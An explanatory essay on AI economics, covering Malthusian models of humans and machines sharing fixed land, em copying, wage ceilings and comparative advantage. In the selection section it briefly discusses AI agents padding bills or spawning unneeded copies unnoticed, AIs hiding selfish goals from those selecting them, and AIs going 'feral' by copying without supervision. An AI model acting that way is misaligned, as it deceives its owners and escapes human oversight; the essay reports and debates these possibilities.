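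Output is 1 with people alone, 2 when people own the land and use machines, and 4 when there are no people at all. Output is therefore a bad measure of how people are doing, even apart from the accounting problems with GDP. Suppose that people own all the land and that each kind's numbers next year are proportional to what it absorbs this year. If the machines keep an extra 0.1 units of output for themselves, say as an agency rent, then in a year the number of people falls from 1.33 to 1.23 and output rises from 2 to 2.07.

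In the long run, the outcome depends on who receives the rent from land, while who owns the machines matters little. When people own all the land, each machine earns exactly enough to cover its upkeep, so its owner makes no profit. Korinek notes that one can describe this economy either as one where humans own everything, including the machines, or as one where the machines are "emancipated but broke". People and machines consume the same amounts under either description.

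### The Iron Law and its exceptions

Korinek then lets machines keep improving while people don't, and allows for many goods and a more general production function. He calls the result the "Iron Law of Population", after Malthus. Both the marginal product of human labour and the number of people go to zero, with three exceptions:

- AIs have no property rights, so the economy stays at the point on the frontier with the most people.
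- AIs have no use for any of the fixed resources needed to make the goods people consume.
- AIs cannot do without human labour, because it is essential for making at least one good that they themselves need.

The one-good example rules out the last two exceptions because people and machines want the same good, made on the same land, and machines can do all the work. If machines also own some property, the Iron Law would presumably apply in full and people would die out.

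To test it, suppose people keep half the land and machines own the other half. At A_m = 4, output is 3.11 and the wage is 0.16, down from 0.25 when people owned everything. People receive rent of 0.78, which supports 0.78 ÷ 0.84 = 0.93 people, alongside 2.18 machines. The wage is lower because machines with an income from land can multiply until they earn only 0.64 of their upkeep from work, and people have to compete with them at that rate.

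At A_m = 10, the wage falls further, to 0.07, but the number of people rises to 2.03. Better machines have raised output and therefore rent, and people still receive half of the rent. The table shows the steady-state number of people for various amounts of land.

| Work done by a machine (A_m) | People own all land | People own half | People own a tenth | Wage if people own half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
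| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.03 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 25.3 | 18.9 | 4.8 | 0.007 |

The number of people falls only along the rows, as people own less land, and never down a column. At A_m = 4, people could give up four ninths of the land and their number would still be 1, the same as before there were machines. At A_m = 100, a tenth of the land supports nearly five times that many.

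Only half of the Iron Law holds in the example. The marginal product of labour goes to zero whoever owns the land, but the number of people goes to zero only if their share of the land shrinks faster than machine productivity, A_m, grows. This is because, when the wage is very low, the number of people is roughly their rent divided by the subsistence cost, and total rent grows in proportion to A_m. If machine productivity doubled ten times, starting from 4, and people's share of the land halved ten times, from 50% to about 0.05%, the population would still be close to 1.

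This result doesn't depend on choosing α = 1/2. If land receives only 5% of output, doubling A_m/s_m multiplies the long-run rent by about 2^19, or more than 500,000. That number isn't realistic, since some other resource would run out first, but it shows that people who keep a given share of the land do even better when land's share of output is small.

A version of the argument also holds without assuming that there is only one good. People who own half the land could stop trading with machines and farm it themselves. In the example, this would support half the population, however good the machines became. Restrepo's zone without AGI rests on the same idea, except that here people have the land the zone needs.

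Korinek probably has in mind a process in which machines acquire more and more land. His slides from September 2018 list several ways this could happen, such as greater productivity, greater patience or brute force, and in the Darden School of Business summary, superintelligent entities command "a growing share of the scarce resources". Korinek also proposes giving people restricted property rights, which would make little sense if people declined even while they kept their land. If machines do acquire more and more land, the Iron Law is quite plausible. Moving down and to the right in the table, from 1.00 to 0.93 to 0.50, the population falls while the economy booms. But this result depends on people selling their land or having it taken from them, and the production function doesn't imply either.

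### Would AIs want the same resources?

People would be safe without any legal protection if AI agents had no use for the resources that feed people. This would have to be true of every important input to human consumption, and it is hard to think of a realistic case. AI agents don't need topsoil, but a solar farm can use the same sunlight as a wheat field, and data centres already compete with households for electricity. Food also takes a lot of energy to produce, as Korinek pointed out in the lecture.

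However, it isn't clear which resource, if any, would hold back growth once labour is no longer scarce. In the same lecture Korinek suggested energy or certain rare earths, but thought neither was the obvious candidate. If every input could be reproduced, as in the AK case that Korinek expects AGI to bring closer, α would be zero and a person would earn A_h however many machines there were. The September 2018 slides therefore identify the scarcity of irreproducible factors as the mechanism that endangers humanity. Without that scarcity, intelligent machines that own property would not cause the problem.

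The exception for essential human labour applies only if AI agents need some good that they cannot make at all without human work, such as chips from a factory that could never run without human technicians. It isn't enough for people to be good at something, or for other people to prefer a human doctor. In the chip example, a growing machine population would need more chips and therefore more technicians, which would keep wages up. But machines improve, and the exception ends as soon as one of them can do the technician's job, even badly at first. While it lasts, it may protect only the people who can do that job.

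### Whether rents have to rise

People who keep their land do well in the example because rent is a fixed fraction of output. That fixed fraction follows from the form of the production function, and a different model could give a different result.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, studies when automation raises the rent on a fixed resource. Consumers in that model buy an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and an ordinary good that also serves as the raw material for the automated one. There is a fixed amount M of the ordinary good. If q is the price of the automated good and X the amount sold, total rent is

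(β/γ)(M − qX),

where β and γ measure how much people care about land and about the ordinary good. Automation lowers q, but rent rises only if total spending on the automated good, qX, falls as well. Let M be 100, β equal γ, and spending on AI services be 20, so that rent is 80. Then AI services become half as expensive. If people buy one and a half times as much, they spend 15 and rent rises to 85. If they buy three times as much, they spend 30 and rent falls to 70.

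This is a fair objection to the claim that AI must make landowners rich. It applies less well to an economy where machines multiply, because in Song's model making the automated good takes no land. AI agents that spent more on computing would also need more sites and power, and would bid up the price of both.

Song also distinguishes a fixed stock of computers from a fixed limit on what they can do. If the world could never build another chip but each chip became vastly more productive, meeting a limited demand for computation would take less and less of the other inputs, and the rent on chips would fall to zero. A hard limit on total computation would keep the rent high. Land could become abundant in the same way as the chips if technology reduced how much of it everyone needed. But Song's zero-rent result assumes fixed demand, and demand isn't fixed in a population that multiplies whenever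 it can afford to.

The same paper has a formula for who ends up using the fixed resource. If δ is the weight people put on it relative to the ordinary good, then each person's share of it is

(1−δ) × share of other purchasing power + δ × share of the resource owned.

Suppose the two groups are people and AI agents, δ = 1/2, and people own half the land but have only 2% of all other purchasing power. People then use 26% of the land and rent the rest of their half to AI agents. If they lost all their other income, they would still use 25%. Song used generative AI extensively for the derivations, but both formulas follow from the assumptions in a few lines of algebra. They support the same conclusion as the test of the Iron Law, but in a model without population growth. People who lose all income from work have less access to a scarce resource, but their access can fall to zero only if they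 lose ownership.

### Machines that absorb without producing

Every machine in Korinek's example does useful work, which is why the human population at A_m = 4 is only 7% smaller than before there were any machines, even though people share the land with 2.18 machines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes, more pessimistically, that an AI agent's work counts towards output only if people can afford to check it. Let v be the share of agents whose work meets this condition. Effective routine labour is then human hours plus v times the number of agents, and the other agents use up resources without adding to output.

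Checking is expensive when mistakes take a long time to show. A compiler finds a programming error in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn that a venture capital investment was bad. Computing power can expand quickly but expert attention cannot, so companies may have an incentive to deploy far more agents than anyone can supervise. In the model, unverified agents act as a predator on the capital stock.

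One can add such agents to Korinek's example by having them take a fixed amount W each year and do no work. The human population must then satisfy L_h + W = √L_h. If W is 0.2, the population falls from 1 to 0.52. If W is more than 0.25, the equation has no solution and the population dies out. At W = 0.2, the agents do far more harm than the 2.18 productive machines while absorbing less than a tenth as much, and they don't need to own land. This is a stronger route to human decline than the Iron Law, at least in this example.

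Unverified work probably wouldn't all be worthless, though. People rely on plenty of work that nobody has checked, and much of it is fine. An agent that completes its task but pads the bill both produces and takes, so it falls between the two models. Neither model contains data on how many agents would be net producers.

### People who own no land

Korinek's model treats humanity as a single group that shares its rent equally. Real people own very different amounts of land, and many own none. Even when humans own every acre, a person who lives on wages alone earns a quarter of the subsistence cost at A_m = 4 and 1% of it at A_m = 100. Landowners could easily afford to support everybody else, since their rent grows with output, but nothing in the model makes them do so. The claim that 4/3 people can live in this economy assumes that landowners provide this support.

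Korinek suggests that the "machines" in the model could also be people who have used technology to enhance themselves. The mathematics would stay the same, because the model distinguishes the two groups only by the resources they absorb and the work they do. The richest people might buy greater intelligence, use it to earn more, and spend the earnings on further enhancement, until unenhanced people on ordinary wages could no longer afford land. Unenhanced people could therefore compete for land with AI agents and enhanced humans at the same time, and those who own no land could lose to both.

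The example also measures human success only by the number of people, because it assumes that every gain supports more people at the same bare subsistence. In rich countries, people have mostly used their gains to live better. Suppose that the population stays at 1 and owns all the land. If A_m is 4, income per person is 1.25, with 0.25 from wages and 1 from rent. If A_m is 10, income per person is 2.6, more than twice what it was before machines.

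Korinek's 2019 slides allow for something in between. There the human population grows at its own rate n when income is at or above subsistence, and more slowly, or not at all, when income is below it:

N_h′ = min(1, x_h/s_h) × (1+n) N_h.

With n = 0, a person who earns three times the subsistence cost has no more children than one who earns exactly that cost, but if everyone falls 10% short, the population shrinks by 10% a year. This seems a more reasonable description of people than the basic model, because wealth raises living standards and poverty is still dangerous.

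### How long it would take

The frontier describes where populations settle, but they could take a long time to get there. The number of machines that an all-machine economy can support is proportional to A_m^((1−α)/α). Doubling machine productivity doubles that number if the land share α is 1/2, but multiplies it by 2^19, as it does rent, if α is 5%. Even if the machine population doubled every year, it would take 19 years to reach the new limit, and people could use that time to earn wages, buy land or change the law. Over such a period, the distribution of income could depend mostly on saving and interest rates, which the example does not include.

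Other models set the populations in advance. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) also has people and AI agents draw on a fixed pool of resources, but it keeps the number of people constant while the number of agents increases linearly. This is convenient for comparing output over a few years, but the model can't be used to answer Korinek's question because income doesn't affect how many people or agents there are.

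In Korinek's model, machines multiply whenever they can pay for it, which lowers wages and raises rents. Suppose A_m = 10 and people and machines each own half the land. If machines multiply until they just cover their upkeep, there are 5.56 of them, the wage is 0.07 and the economy supports 2.03 people. If the number of machines were held at 1, each would earn more than twice its upkeep. The wage would more than double to 0.15, but rents would be so much lower that the economy could support only 0.98 people. So a worker without land would want to limit the number of machines, while a landowner would want as many as possible.

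## Whether AI populations grow until each earns only subsistence

In Korinek's model, machines multiply whenever they can cover their upkeep. Real AI systems would multiply only if somebody copied them and paid for the hardware. Since the early 1990s, Robin Hanson has been studying who would do that. One of his models ends with falling pay and a huge machine population, much like Korinek's, although no human or machine in it cares about having descendants.

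### Investors who build workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), starts from the production function

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ,

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. Labour is the sum of people and intelligent machines, so one machine can replace one person. Nothing wears out, and new machines start work at once. Hanson chose deliberately conservative numbers: the human population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, doubling every input raises output by only 71%, as if some unlisted input such as land were fixed.

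Someone who buys an intelligent machine gives up interest on the money and also loses resale value as computers get cheaper. The machine must therefore earn

(I + d)P

a year, where P is its price, I the interest rate and d the rate at which prices fall. With interest at 10% and d at about 35% (a halving every two years), a $10,000 machine must earn about $4,500 a year. While people will do the same work for less, nobody builds such machines. In the meantime ordinary computers make workers more productive, so wages rise with output per person. Once a machine costs no more than a worker, investors build enough of them to keep the wage at (I + d)P. From then on the wage halves every two years, as P does.

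Growth speeds up because labour stops being an input that grows by 1.5% a year and becomes one that factories can make ever more cheaply. If a is the growth rate of technology and n that of the human population, the long-run growth rates are

before: (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ) = 4.3%

after: (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − α − β − γ) = 45%.

Output doubles every 16 years before the change and every 18 months after it. These rates imply that the total number of human and machine workers doubles every ten and a half months. After ten years there are about 2,900 times as many workers, output is 90 times larger, and the wage is 1/32 of what it was. But if people as a group had kept a constant fraction of all capital, their capital income per person would be about 78 times higher.

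In this model, a machine's pay falls because hardware gets cheaper. The pay still buys as much hardware as before, so the machine is no closer to being switched off. A human worker whose pay fell at the same rate would eventually be unable to afford enough food, because food prices don't halve every two years as hardware prices do in the model.

Hanson checked that the result doesn't depend on machines learning every job at once. In a version with many job types, machines could go from doing a quarter of them to three quarters in four years. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. If technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate, shifting less than 4% of labour's share to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. The paper also mentions a projection from historical trends that put the transition to such growth around 2025. That date has passed, and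 the world economy still takes more than 15 years to double. This is evidence against the projection, but only weak evidence against the model, because the model doesn't predict a date.

### Copies of people

Hanson's earlier paper, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), imagined a different kind of machine, software that models one person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Such an upload, which Hanson later called an em (short for emulation), would be an AI agent with preferences of its own, because it would have the preferences of the person it came from.

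Suppose a contract lawyer has become an upload and doesn't mind whether copies are made. An investor offers to lend a copy the money for its own computer, and the lawyer agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still find life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until pay for contract law has dropped to the lowest level this lawyer would accept. Even if most lawyers refuse, a few willing ones are enough to lower pay this far, provided they can't conspire to keep wages up. Many of the others lose their jobs, and copies of one person could end up doing much of the world's contract law.

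Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs as brain emulations ("ems"), and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages should fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson split an em's wage into the cost of hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs $10,000 a year and training costs $1 million, spread over copies that each work for one year. Before the extra, each copy must earn $11,000 if there are 1,000 copies, but $110,000 if there are only ten. Pay could therefore stay high in jobs that need few workers and a lot of training.

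The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached similar conclusions about AIs in general in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom considers multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes control of the world. If substitutes for human workers are cheap and arrive quickly, governments regulate little and the law protects property well, human wages fall to about the price of the substitutes and nearly all income goes to capital. Bostrom adds that if new people, ems or other AIs receive resources from a common pool, their numbers will probably grow until resources run short, because the types that reproduce most will come to dominate. This need not happen if parents have to provide for their offspring from their own resources.

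### The argument in four premises

Hanson and Bostrom use different models, but the case for a Malthusian outcome comes down to the same four premises:

- Copying is cheap and permitted.
- Some AIs, or some owners of AIs, want more copies.
- Competition drives an AI's pay down to its running cost.
- Some fixed factor limits output.

Suppose that an AI earns $50,000 a year and costs $10,000 a year to run, including the replacement of its hardware. Another copy would make a profit of $40,000 a year for whoever paid for it, so somebody makes one. If an AI's marginal product is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of AIs, each earns $25,000 when there are four times as many, which is still more than it costs to run. Copying continues until there are 25 times as many, when each earns only the $10,000 it costs to run.

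For every original AI, total pay has risen from $50,000 to $250,000, but running costs use up all of it. The owner of the fixed factor does better, because rent equals total pay under this square-root rule and so has risen by the same amount, and none of it has to cover running costs.

### Limits on copying

Copying AI software costs almost nothing, and the main expense is the hardware to run it. Hanson guessed in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that the first human-level machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. If computing capacity keeps doubling every ten months, as Trammell and Korinek report for Nvidia's chips, it will grow 25-fold in under four years. The need for hardware can therefore delay the Malthusian outcome but probably can't prevent it.

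A law could keep AI earnings above subsistence by limiting the number of AIs. If governments capped it at four times the original number, each AI would earn $25,000, or $15,000 more than it costs to run. Whoever held the right to run an AI would collect the difference. But so would anyone who ran one illegally, and Hanson expects this to create a sprawling black market unless enforcement is global and draconian. The same goes for a law that allowed only AIs "born" with enough wealth for a life of leisure. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson similarly accepts that strong global coordination could hold numbers down, but thinks the surveillance it needs would be hard to manage.

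Hanson may be too pessimistic about enforcement. A data centre that runs a million AIs needs all or much of a power station's output, which is difficult to hide from a government that is looking for it. A country that refused to join would be a bigger problem, because it would attract the business that others had banned. Hanson suggested taxing copies instead. In the example, a tax of $15,000 per AI would also stop the copying at four times the original number, and it would raise $60,000 for every original AI.

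### Who has to want more copies

Even if an AI doesn't want to multiply, its owner may copy it to make money. If a firm can run another copy for $10,000 and sell its work for $50,000, the firm profits whatever the AI's own goals are. Hanson considered machines that are slaves, illegal residents, free renters of their own hardware, or free debtors who face repossession, and found that his main conclusions hardly depend on which is most common.

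Goals matter more for AIs that control their own money. They might prefer studying mathematics, serving people or saving to making copies of themselves. If all of them did, and no owner made copies for profit, their number could stay at the original level and each could go on earning $50,000. But this requires nearly all AIs to refrain from copying. If 99% never make copies and the other 1% double their numbers every year, the total still reaches 25 times its original level in a little over 11 years. Mazeika and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between what models prefer and what would help them replicate, but this isn't very reassuring when a small minority could cause so much growth.

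An AI might also spend its money on running faster instead of on copies. A comment on *Superintelligence 18*, the next instalment of the reading guide, describes families of ems that have to choose between more members and faster ones. Choosing speed would keep the population smaller, but an AI that runs ten times as fast needs roughly ten times the computing power. It also does about ten times the work, which lowers the price of that work just as ten copies would.

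### Agreements on numbers

Copies of the same mind have unusually good reasons to trust each other, and Hanson expected some copy families to decide centrally how many members to have, to keep their price up. In *The Age of Em*, he calls such families clans and describes them negotiating over labour, borrowing money and accepting legal liability as units.

If one clan supplied all the AIs in the example, it would do best to stop at 6.25 times the original number. Each member would then earn $20,000, and the clan's total income after running costs would be $62,500 for every original AI, up from $40,000. With free copying, total income after running costs would be zero.

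Competition among even a few clans would remove most of the gain. If each clan chooses its size to maximise its own surplus, taking the other clans' sizes as given, two clans would drive pay down to $13,333 and ten would drive it down to $10,526. Hanson expects about 1,000 clans to earn most wages. With that many, a clan that limited its own size would have almost no effect on pay, so the clans would have to agree to limit their sizes. A handful of companies make today's most advanced AI, so prices well above running cost are quite possible, but the profit would go to the companies and not to the AIs.

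Coordination among AIs would also hurt people who live on rent. If a single clan limits the AI population to 6.25, rent is $125,000, half what it would be with free copying.

### Who pays for a new copy

The same example meets Bostrom's condition about the common pool if AIs own the fixed factor jointly and every new copy gets an equal share of the rent. A copy can then survive on pay below its running cost, because the rent makes up the difference. The AI population grows to 100 times its original size, at which point each AI earns $5,000 from work, receives $5,000 in rent and has nothing left over after covering its running cost.

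| What stops the copying | AIs for each original AI | Pay per AI | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes copies | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| One clan sets the total | 6.25 | $20,000 | $125,000 |
| Two rival clans | 14 | $13,333 | $187,500 |
| Ten rival clans | 22.6 | $10,526 | $237,500 |
| Each copy must cover its own cost | 25 | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| All AIs share the rent equally | 100 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

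The obvious way to avoid the outcome in the last row is to make each family pay for its own copies. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* pointed out that this happens by default in a simple market economy. A family that copied too much would become poor, while the others kept what they had. Another commenter objected that families who spend less on work and competition would have to defend their property against military, political or hacking attacks by more efficient families. The proposal then needs an authority strong enough to protect them, which nearly gives up the assumption that no single agent is in control.

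Voting causes a similar problem. If each copy could vote, a family could make enough copies to form a majority and then vote itself a share of everybody's rent, which would turn private property back into a common pool. One of the commenters therefore proposed giving each family a fixed number of votes, whatever its size.

### Resources that outgrow the population

The argument for collapsing wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also depends on a fixed factor of production. Without one, the 25th copy in the example would earn as much as the first.

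The same is true for a while if the scarce input grows fast enough. Average income can rise in the long run only if the economy grows faster than the population (Bostrom 2009). The economy has done so for two centuries, partly because children take about 20 years to raise and people often choose to have few. If the scarce input doubled every year and the number of AIs doubled every two years, pay in the example would rise from $50,000 to about $71,000 after two years. If the rates were swapped, it would fall to about $35,000.

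AIs would probably win that race, because factories can make them as fast as anything else. Sunlight leaves room for energy use to grow roughly 5,000-fold, but energy use would reach that limit in under 11 years if it doubled as often as the number of workers in Hanson's growth model. Settling other planets would provide limited help, because the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, as a commenter on *Superintelligence 17* noted. Between the 100th and the 200th year, that volume would grow at most eightfold, while a population that doubles every year would become about 10^30 times larger.

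Scarcity could also raise the cost of the machines. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, notes that computers depend on increasingly scarce elements, whereas human bodies consist of common ones that nature recycles. If the running cost in the example rose to $20,000, copying would stop at 6.25 times the original number, the same point as with a single clan. But the AIs would gain nothing, because the whole $20,000 would go to the suppliers of chips and power.

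### Selection and domestication

The second premise would be more plausible if competition itself produced AIs that want to multiply. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will. Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that their differences affect how many successors they leave, and that their successors inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AIs in a competitive economy meet these conditions. Because evolution usually favours selfishness, he expects it to favour AIs that preserve themselves and seek power.

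Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept the conditions but not the conclusion. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, because a dog that bites people is unlikely to have puppies. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw. Lines of descent are also much less clear in AI than in biology, because developers borrow from each other's products and redesign whole systems at once.

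Hendrycks expects competition to push companies into using whatever works, even if it is deceptive. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers and regulators demanded it. The comparison is only partly convincing. Plane crashes are obvious, but an owner may never notice that an AI agent pads its bills or starts more copies than a job needs, and so can't select against that behavior.

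An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular, because an AI must already be selfish to want to hide its selfishness. Their reply answers the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it is weaker if training sometimes produces unintended goals, as it seems to have done with the models that avoid dull tasks.

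The domestication reply also mostly fails to answer the population argument. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Farmers bred these animals for profit, as they once bred draught horses, regardless of what the animals wanted. Perfectly obedient AIs would likewise multiply to 25 times their original number if their owners were competing for profit. Domestication can prevent the outcome in the last row of the table, because no owner who wants to make money would use rent to support an AI that earns $5,000 and costs $10,000.

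However, owners are also subject to selection. Pueyo argues that markets favour the firms that grow fastest, whatever goals their programmers chose, and that growth depends mainly on the earnings a firm keeps. Suppose two firms both earn 20% a year on their capital, and one pays out half of that to shareholders. After 20 years, the firm that pays nothing is 5.7 times as large as the other. In the extreme case, firms that pay no human anything would crowd out the rest. Pueyo's thought experiment assumes almost no political limits on markets, and investors have no apparent reason to fund a firm that will never pay them. But a non-profit organisation or a firm owned by other firms could behave this way, and its AIs would barely count as domesticated.

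Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. Exact copies wouldn't evolve, but if variants appeared and competed for computing time and money, selection would favour the ones best at surviving and spreading. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. But even if each lineage planned for itself, the ones that planned to expand would outnumber the ones that didn't, unless the lineages also agreed on a total population.

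### Low pay, wealth and welfare

An AI whose pay only covers its running cost can still have money to spare if it also receives rent. If the AIs in the example own the fixed factor but require each new copy to earn its running cost, there are 25 AIs for each original one. Rent averages $10,000 per AI on top of $10,000 in pay, so half of their income is free for other things. If people own the fixed factor, the AIs' pay is the same, but running costs take all of it.

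Selection may even favour wealth over numbers. Hanson expects uploads that copy themselves recklessly to be numerous for a time and then lose out, because the lineages that earn the best return on their money grow most in the long run. Suppose one lineage invests $1 million in copies that return 5% a year, and another invests the same amount in land that returns 10%. After 20 years they have about $2.7 million and $6.7 million, so the second can buy far more copies. Uploads that spend on luxuries without becoming more productive would also lose out, so the lineages that succeed might not live well even if they were rich.

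Low pay doesn't have to mean misery. *The Age of Em* by Hanson describes ems (emulated human brains) who work most of the time for near-subsistence wages but need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime. They spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings that cost very little. In a comment on *Superintelligence 18*, a sceptic replied that competition would allow this comfort only where it didn't distract ems from work. Econlib (2016) makes the related criticism that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, so we can't predict how ems would live from how people live now.

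The range of possible lives is wider for minds that don't start as copies of people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds that could be far happier than any human. Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a much bleaker scenario in which engineers take uploaded minds apart and connect the useful modules to modules from other minds. Either kind of system could earn exactly what it costs to run, say $10,000 a year.

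## Whether human work would still pay a living

An AI that costs $10,000 a year to run and works 5,000 hours a year breaks even at $2 an hour. To match that price, a person who takes a hundred times as long to do the same work would have to accept two cents an hour. Many economists reply that people would still find jobs because of comparative advantage. They may well be right, but the principle gives very little indication of what those jobs would pay.

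### What comparative advantage guarantees

Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by performing it. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or repair ten machines, while a person can write one report or repair one machine. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each repair, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person five reports in exchange for a repair, it saves five, and the person ends the hour with five reports instead of one. Both gain from any trade of between one and ten reports per repair.

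This stays true however good the AI becomes, as long as it is better at some things than at others. But the theorem guarantees only that the person does at least as well as they would alone. If a day's food costs 20 reports, a person who works alone for eight hours and makes eight reports will starve. Selling eight repairs at two reports each raises their earnings to 16, and they still starve. The theorem also assumes, as *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, that both sides really have the option of being left alone. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay, makes the general point that the principle does not determine wages, the number of jobs or how the gains are divided.

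People would probably get very good terms. If there are so many AIs that some of them do repairs anyway, a repair sells for ten reports, because an AI gives up ten reports to do one. Restrepo notes that the same thing happens in international trade when one country is much larger than the other. The larger country produces both goods, and its production costs set their relative price. The person then receives the entire gain from trade, earning ten reports an hour. Whether they can live on that depends on how much food ten reports will buy.

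### The wage ceiling

Restrepo's ceiling on wages, the cost of the computation that would replace a worker, is easy to put into numbers. If h is the AI time that replaces one hour of a person's work, and p is the price of an hour of AI time, then

wage ≤ h × p.

Suppose an AI works 100 times as fast as a person. While chips are scarce, an hour of the AI's work might sell for $100, so a person doing the same work can earn at most $1 an hour, or $10 for a ten-hour day. Once copying has pushed the price down to a running cost of $2, the person can earn at most two cents an hour, or 20 cents for the same day.

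| AI time that replaces an hour of human work | AI-hour at $100 | AI-hour at $10 | AI-hour at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 hour | $1 | $0.10 | $0.02 |
| 1/10 hour | $10 | $1 | $0.20 |
| 1/2 hour | $50 | $5 | $1 |
| 2 hours | $200 | $20 | $4 |

Workers in Restrepo's model move to the work they can do that would take the most computation to replace. A translator in the first row might retrain as a plumber in the third and earn up to fifty times as much. But Restrepo finds that people in jobs that employers never automate earn less than the ceiling, because so many people are already willing to do those jobs that buying computation for them isn't worthwhile.

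These dollar figures can mislead. If the price of an AI-hour falls from $100 to $2 and food also becomes fifty times cheaper, the worker can buy as much food as before. This is roughly why total wages don't fall in Restrepo's model, where computation and labour are the only scarce inputs. But a wage of two cents is a disaster if food needs land or energy that AIs are also bidding for, because the price of food then won't fall as far.

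### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in January 2025, put the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. His argument uses the production function Y = AL^aK^b, in which AI workers count as labour L and the exponents sum to less than one because land is fixed. The wage is aAL^(a−1)K^b.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the wage falls by 94% if AIs multiply the workforce by 1,000 before anyone builds more factories or railways. Technology A would have to improve sixteenfold to make up for that. If capital also grows by a factor of 1,000, the wage only halves, and doubling A restores it. Barnett therefore thinks wages could hold steady or even rise for many years while AIs build infrastructure and speed up research.

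Barnett is pessimistic about the long run because technology has limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, which is hardly possible. Productivity growth must therefore end at some point, and the scarcity of land will then dominate. Wages could then fall below what a human needs to survive, to the cost of the energy an AI uses.

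The long-run argument is convincing, but it gives almost no indication of timing. A limit that binds in 30,000 years, or even 500, can't support a forecast for 2045, so the one-in-three estimate depends on AIs multiplying faster than factories and other equipment. Barnett calls the figures guesses, and they also allow for regulation that protects human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers.

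*Wages under superintelligence* describes the extreme case of workers losing capital to robots. If an AI can get $50,000 a year out of a machine and a person can get only $20,000, the AI will outbid the person for it. If this is true of every tool, people are left with what they can produce with their bare hands, even if AIs are building new machines quickly. A commenter replied that people could live better than that outside the main economy, as the Amish do, but they would need land, as they would in Restrepo's zone without AGI.

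### How long chips stay scarce

The economist Noah Smith made the best-known case for optimism in a 2024 essay, which he later reposted with clarifications (Smith 2026, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. But AI needs computing power and people don't, so he argues that as long as computing power is limited, its owners will save it for the most valuable work.

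In Smith's example, a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour's appointment. A given amount of computing power would produce $1,000 as a doctor in that hour, but $2,000 as an electrical engineer. So the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value from the appointment. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives a similar example, in which radiologists keep the work that needs judgement while AI reads thousands of routine scans.

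The example depends on the computing power being worth $2,000 in engineering. Replacing the human doctor takes a fifth of it, worth $400, so the ceiling is well above the $200 that the doctor's work is worth. If chips become so plentiful that the best remaining use of the same computing power is worth only $100, a fifth of it costs $20, and the price of a human appointment falls to $20 too.

Smith argues that this won't happen, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. However, the price of computing power depends on its least valuable use, and competing suppliers will keep adding chips until that use is worth no more than the cost of another chip. Greater wealth can raise the price for a while, but the higher price gives suppliers a reason to build more.

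A better argument is that chips may be hard to make for reasons unrelated to energy. Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is some evidence of a bottleneck, but a factory that costs twice as much and produces four times the computing power still makes computing cheaper. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* disagrees with Smith, arguing that comparative advantage matters little once AI is capable and cheap enough, but it grants that this claim describes the limiting case. Until then, whether human work pays a living depends heavily on the cost and supply of computing power.

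AIs that buy for themselves might help human workers. If they want computing power for their own projects, they bid up its price, which raises the wage ceiling. But they would also spend money on land and power stations, which would make food more expensive. In the 2026 version, Smith says the real danger is data centres taking the land and energy people need, and suggests limiting how much of either data centres can use.

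### Work that is hard to automate

People could also keep their income if some tasks remained very hard for machines. *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, from the Brookings Institution, divides the economy into thinking and physical work, each of which needs the other. Thinking work becomes cheap first, so people move into physical jobs. Wages can rise or fall, and the direction can change as automation proceeds. More thinking makes builders more useful, which pushes their wages up, but it also sends former analysts to look for building work, which pushes wages down.

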